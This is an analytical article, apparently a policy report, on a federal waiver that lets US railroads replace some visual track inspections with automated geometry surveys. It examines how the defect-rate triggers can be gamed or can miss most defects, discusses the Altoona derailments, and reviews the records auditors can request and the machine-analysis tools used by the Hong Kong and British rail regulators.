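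The regulator advised railroads to consider routes, tonnage and traffic mix when forming groups, and gave the example of a large railroad dividing 20 or more subdivisions into five groups. CSX does not seem to have followed that advice, since its single group spans "every service lane", according to BMWED. A breach has greater consequences for a large group, because it would restore the old schedule on all 4,516 miles, but it is so unlikely that it is a weak deterrent.

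Union Pacific did the opposite and divided 2,198 miles into ten groups of about 220 miles each. In a group that small, one multiclass drop defect breaks the 0.1 limit unless the surveys cover at least 1,000 miles, which takes nearly five passes. Three of Union Pacific's groups exceeded the limit in the first month. BMWED treats this as a warning sign, and it may be one, but a single defect in each group could also explain it. Union Pacific looks worse than CSX partly because it chose the stricter arrangement.

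The monthly reports must give the subdivision and milepost of every defect and the start and end of every survey, so the regulator can calculate a defect rate for each subdivision. It can then ask about a subdivision with a high rate even when the average does not set off the trigger.

### Lowering the rate without repairing the track

The wide gauge in the earlier example, 4 feet 9⅝ inches, was a defect on Class 4 track but would have been legal on Class 3. A railroad could therefore impose a 40-mile-an-hour limit on the whole line the day before a survey, record no defect at that spot, and lift the limit the day after, letting trains run at 60 over the same wide gauge.

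The regulator explicitly bans this as data manipulation. It encourages railroads to slow trains over known problems, as long as they keep the restriction in place until the repair is done. Railroads do not have to include repair records in their monthly reports, but they must produce them on request. A good request would cover every speed restriction that began in the week before a survey and ended in the week after, along with its repair record.

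Extra surveys of good track also lower the rate. A group might have two 100-mile lines, one with a single defect and the other with five. Surveying each once gives six defects in 200 miles, or 3.0 per 100 miles. If the railroad then repairs the first line and surveys it three more times, the total is six defects in 500 miles, or 1.2 per 100 miles. Frequent surveys are useful, so the regulator shouldn't discourage them. It could weight each line by its length rather than by the miles tested.

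Missed surveys can also make the defect rate look lower than it is, because a line that nobody measured adds no defects to the count. The waiver requires the railroad to list survey gaps each month and report what it did about them, but the automatic return to the old schedule depends only on the two defect rates.

### What the limits leave out

The main weakness is that the trigger measures track geometry, while inspectors mostly find other kinds of problems. The figures below are the union's counts from railroad records that predate use of the waiver.

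| Railroad | Defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects among them |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 (2%) |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 (2%) |
| CSX | 252 | 0 |

Fewer visual inspections delay the discovery of the other 98 per cent or more. At first, neither rate would show the delay, and both might improve because monthly surveys catch more geometry defects. A railroad could stay well within the limits while loose bolts and cracked joint bars accumulated. Rotten ties would set off the trigger only after the gauge had widened.

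Even for geometry, the trigger is incomplete, because the rates count only the defects that instruments find. In BNSF's records, according to BMWED, inspectors found at least 42 multiclass geometry defects and automated surveys found ten. If the two sets do not overlap, the rates would have left out about four-fifths of the worst geometry defects. Some defects may well be in both sets, since inspectors also visit places that the instruments have flagged.

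A trigger for the other defects is harder to design because it could not use the number that the railroad's own inspectors find, which falls when they inspect less. Using that number would also give managers a reason to discourage reports. A better measure would be the number that federal inspectors find on a sample of waiver lines, compared with the number on similar lines still on the old schedule. Suppose they search 300 miles of each kind of line and find 90 serious defects on the old schedule and 135 on the new one. If the schedules were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 300 trials. Walking 600 miles at two miles an hour takes 300 hours, or about eight working weeks for one inspector, which the agency could spare.

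### The regulator's other powers

The decision letter includes several safeguards against this weakness. The strongest allows the regulator to pause a railroad's waiver even if the railroad has met every condition. Grounds include track-caused derailments, inadequate instruments and "significant discrepancies" between the findings of federal and railroad inspectors. This power could deal with everything the limits miss. But the regulator did not define "significant" or commit to a minimum number of inspections, so the safeguard depends on its willingness to inspect.

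Railroads must also report every defect that inspectors find, with the rule it breaches, and state how far they have reduced visual inspections. These are probably the most useful data in the scheme, although a fall in defects found may mean either that the track has improved or that inspectors have looked less. In an annual report, each railroad must itself compare the track's condition with its condition just before the waiver began. The regulator has not specified how to measure condition.

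Railroads must notify the regulator within 24 hours of any derailment on waiver track, however small the damage. The rule prevents railroads from leaving out minor derailments, but the notice comes after the failure that inspection should have prevented.

The regulator may also run its own survey vehicles over waiver lines and compare the results, which is a good check on the railroad's instruments and reviewers. If a federal car finds ten defects where the railroad reported two a few days earlier, the difference needs an explanation. One pass over the roughly 30,600 miles in the first three railroads' notices would take about a fifth of the federal cars' annual mileage. But these are geometry cars, so they miss the same kinds of defects as the trigger.

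The survey programme has also had management problems. DOT OIG (2022), the transport department's internal auditor, found that the agency needed better reporting and better goals for using the vehicles before it could be sure of targeting its resources well. HSToday reported that the agency then had eight vehicles and an outdated measure of how much it used them. The agency accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations. A December 2025 work list from FRA (2025) includes support for the waivers among the programme's tasks but gives no mileage for it.

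CSX declined to collect the optional data on injuries, earlier detection and efficiency, so the regulator will have no approved measure from CSX of the benefits the industry claimed. The regulator could require such data before allowing any further reduction in visual inspections.

### The first monthly reports

Each report is due within five days of the end of the month, and the regulator has promised to publish the reports with its own analysis. Neither BMWED in June nor Union Pacific in September cited any such analysis, and the two drew opposing conclusions of their own.

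BMWED counted about 3,573 defects that inspectors found in the first month and 454 that automated surveys found. Its separate figures for the two territories then using the waiver, BNSF's southern lines and Union Pacific's routes, total 3,170 and 247, respectively. The higher figures may cover a longer period or more track. The union also found that BNSF's first submission had no derailment data, although every monthly report must list all derailments.

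Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that automated surveys have found more than 200 geometry defects on the railroad's waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspections alone. This is compatible with the union's totals, which include every type of defect. Union Pacific adds that 96 per cent of the defects its inspectors found on those routes could safely wait for routine maintenance. That is a fair objection to raw counts, but the other 4 per cent could not wait, and the waiver's limits do not account for them.

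Union Pacific says its inspections exceed the weekly minimum and that coverage rose from over 17,000 track miles in March to over 29,000 in June. If those are miles of visual inspection on the waiver routes, inspectors covered the routes about three times a week in June, which is more than the old rules required, and the results cannot show whether weekly inspection is safe. However, BMWED says it has confirmation that the railroad cut visual inspections to once a week. The reduction in visual inspections must be reported, and that figure should settle the disagreement.

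### Five derailments at Altoona

Trains derailed five times in 2026 on Norfolk Southern's main line in and near Altoona, Pennsylvania. The waiver has covered the line since 2 August.

| Date | Cars derailed | Waiver available? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | About 65 | No |
| 7 March | 17 | No |
| 11 August | 12 | Yes, for nine days |
| 23 October | Several | Yes |
| 1 December | 5 | Yes |

The derailment rate more than doubled after the waiver, from two in seven months to three in four months, but the increase could be due to chance. If five derailments fell at random between 1 January and 1 December, three or more would land in the last four months about a quarter of the time.

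*Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports that the December derailment was the 20th on the railroad's tracks in Blair County since 2014. Five of those happened in the 11 months from February to December, and the other 15 in the previous 12 years, a rate of 1.25 a year. At that rate, five in 11 months would happen by chance less than once in 100 years, so something may be wrong with the line. But the run of derailments began before the waiver. People also noticed Altoona because of the cluster, and among hundreds of counties with busy railways, a few will have a very bad year by chance.

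If Norfolk Southern kept up its visual inspections there, as it told the Altoona Mirror in late October, the waiver did not cause the August and October derailments. The railroad made that statement too early for it to cover December.

The cause of each derailment also matters, because a mechanical fault on a train has nothing to do with how often people inspect the track. The railroad attributed one of the first two derailments to a mechanical fault and the other to the track, according to WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve, investigators looking into cause* (2026). The railroad reported these causes itself, because federal investigators normally get involved only after a death, a serious injury or something equally serious. The local congressman, John Joyce, has since asked the regulator and the railroad whether they will investigate the repeated derailments and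 why routine inspections did not reveal the risk, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026).

To decide whether a reduced inspection schedule was to blame, an investigator would have to determine whether the track failed, whether an inspector could have seen the defect, and whether the railroad had skipped an inspection after the defect became visible.

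Favorable safety results need the same scrutiny. Union Pacific reports no track-caused derailments on its waiver routes by September, while BMWED counted three derailments there in just over a month. Both can be right if the three had causes other than the track, but the railroad supplies the analysis of what caused them. Even if there were no track-caused derailments in five months, the underlying rate could still be as high as about seven a year, by the rule of three (at 95% confidence).

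### Records an auditor should see

The monthly reports contain much of what an auditor needs, but some of the most revealing records are available only if the regulator asks.

| Record | Required in the monthly report? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Survey gaps | Yes | The same places missed month after month |
| Software version | Not explicitly | A jump in the defect rate on the day of an update |
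| Changes to alarm thresholds | No | A looser setting that nobody tested or approved |
| Alerts that reviewers rejected | No | High rejection rates for one reviewer, instrument or line |
| Overdue repairs | Partly: the remedy, but no repair date | The same defect in successive surveys |
| Temporary speed limits | Partly: existing limits at reported defects | Limits that ended after a survey without a repair |

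Rejected alerts deserve the most attention because the trigger counts only the alerts that reviewers accept. If CSX's software had reported 700 exceptions in April and reviewers had rejected 640 of them, the published rate would still have been 0.22 per 100 miles. Counting all 700 would have raised it to 2.6, over the limit. The published rate would also have been 0.22 if the software had reported 65 exceptions and reviewers had rejected five, so the rate doesn't show how many were rejected. An auditor should recheck a sample of the rejections against the strip charts.

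The auditor should also trace some surveys through their alerts to the repairs, and some repairs back to the surveys. In Union Pacific's first submission, BMWED found defects at places where the records did not clearly show any inspection. Tracing individual cases would show whether this was a clerical error or a missing survey.

### Regulators that use machine analysis

Regulators have too few inspectors to examine everything, and some now use software to decide where to look. Hong Kong's railway regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, oversees more than 1,100 registered safety-critical items, such as brakes, rail welds and signalling relays. Maintenance staff have only about two hours a night to work on the railway. The department's software reads incident reports and records of postponed maintenance, extracts the equipment, place and cause, and matches them to the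 register. It then calculates

risk score = weighted incidents + weighted maintenance deferrals

and scales the result from 0 to 100. Recent, frequent and serious events weigh more, and staff can adjust the weights. If a type of brake has failed four times in a year and the operator has also postponed work on it, it will rank high.

The department tried the software on two years of records, alongside its usual method. After tuning, the language model reached 95 per cent accuracy, meaning it found 95 per cent of the labels staff had chosen. This figure does not measure whether the top-ranked items were in worse condition than the rest. The department could check this by also inspecting some low-ranked items and comparing the results.

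The score also depends on what the operator reports. An item that is deteriorating but has had no incident or postponed repair gets a low score. An operator that records every postponement also attracts more inspections than one that does not. The regulator therefore needs to check separately that the records are complete.

Britain's Office of Rail and Road has built a more modest tool called WAISI (Workshopping AI Support Individual). It searches selected internal documents for evidence the regulator's asset management team may have overlooked, and shows its working so that staff can check the sources. The regulator also planned to explore by the end of September 2026 whether AI could find emerging risks in companies' submissions and monitoring data. It will include the outcome in its end-of-year reporting.

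Showing the working helps staff reject a bad suggestion, but it does not reveal relevant evidence that the tool missed. The regulator could test for such gaps by giving the tool only the documents that existed before a known failure, such as one of the derailments on track that nobody had measured, and checking whether it flags the warning signs.
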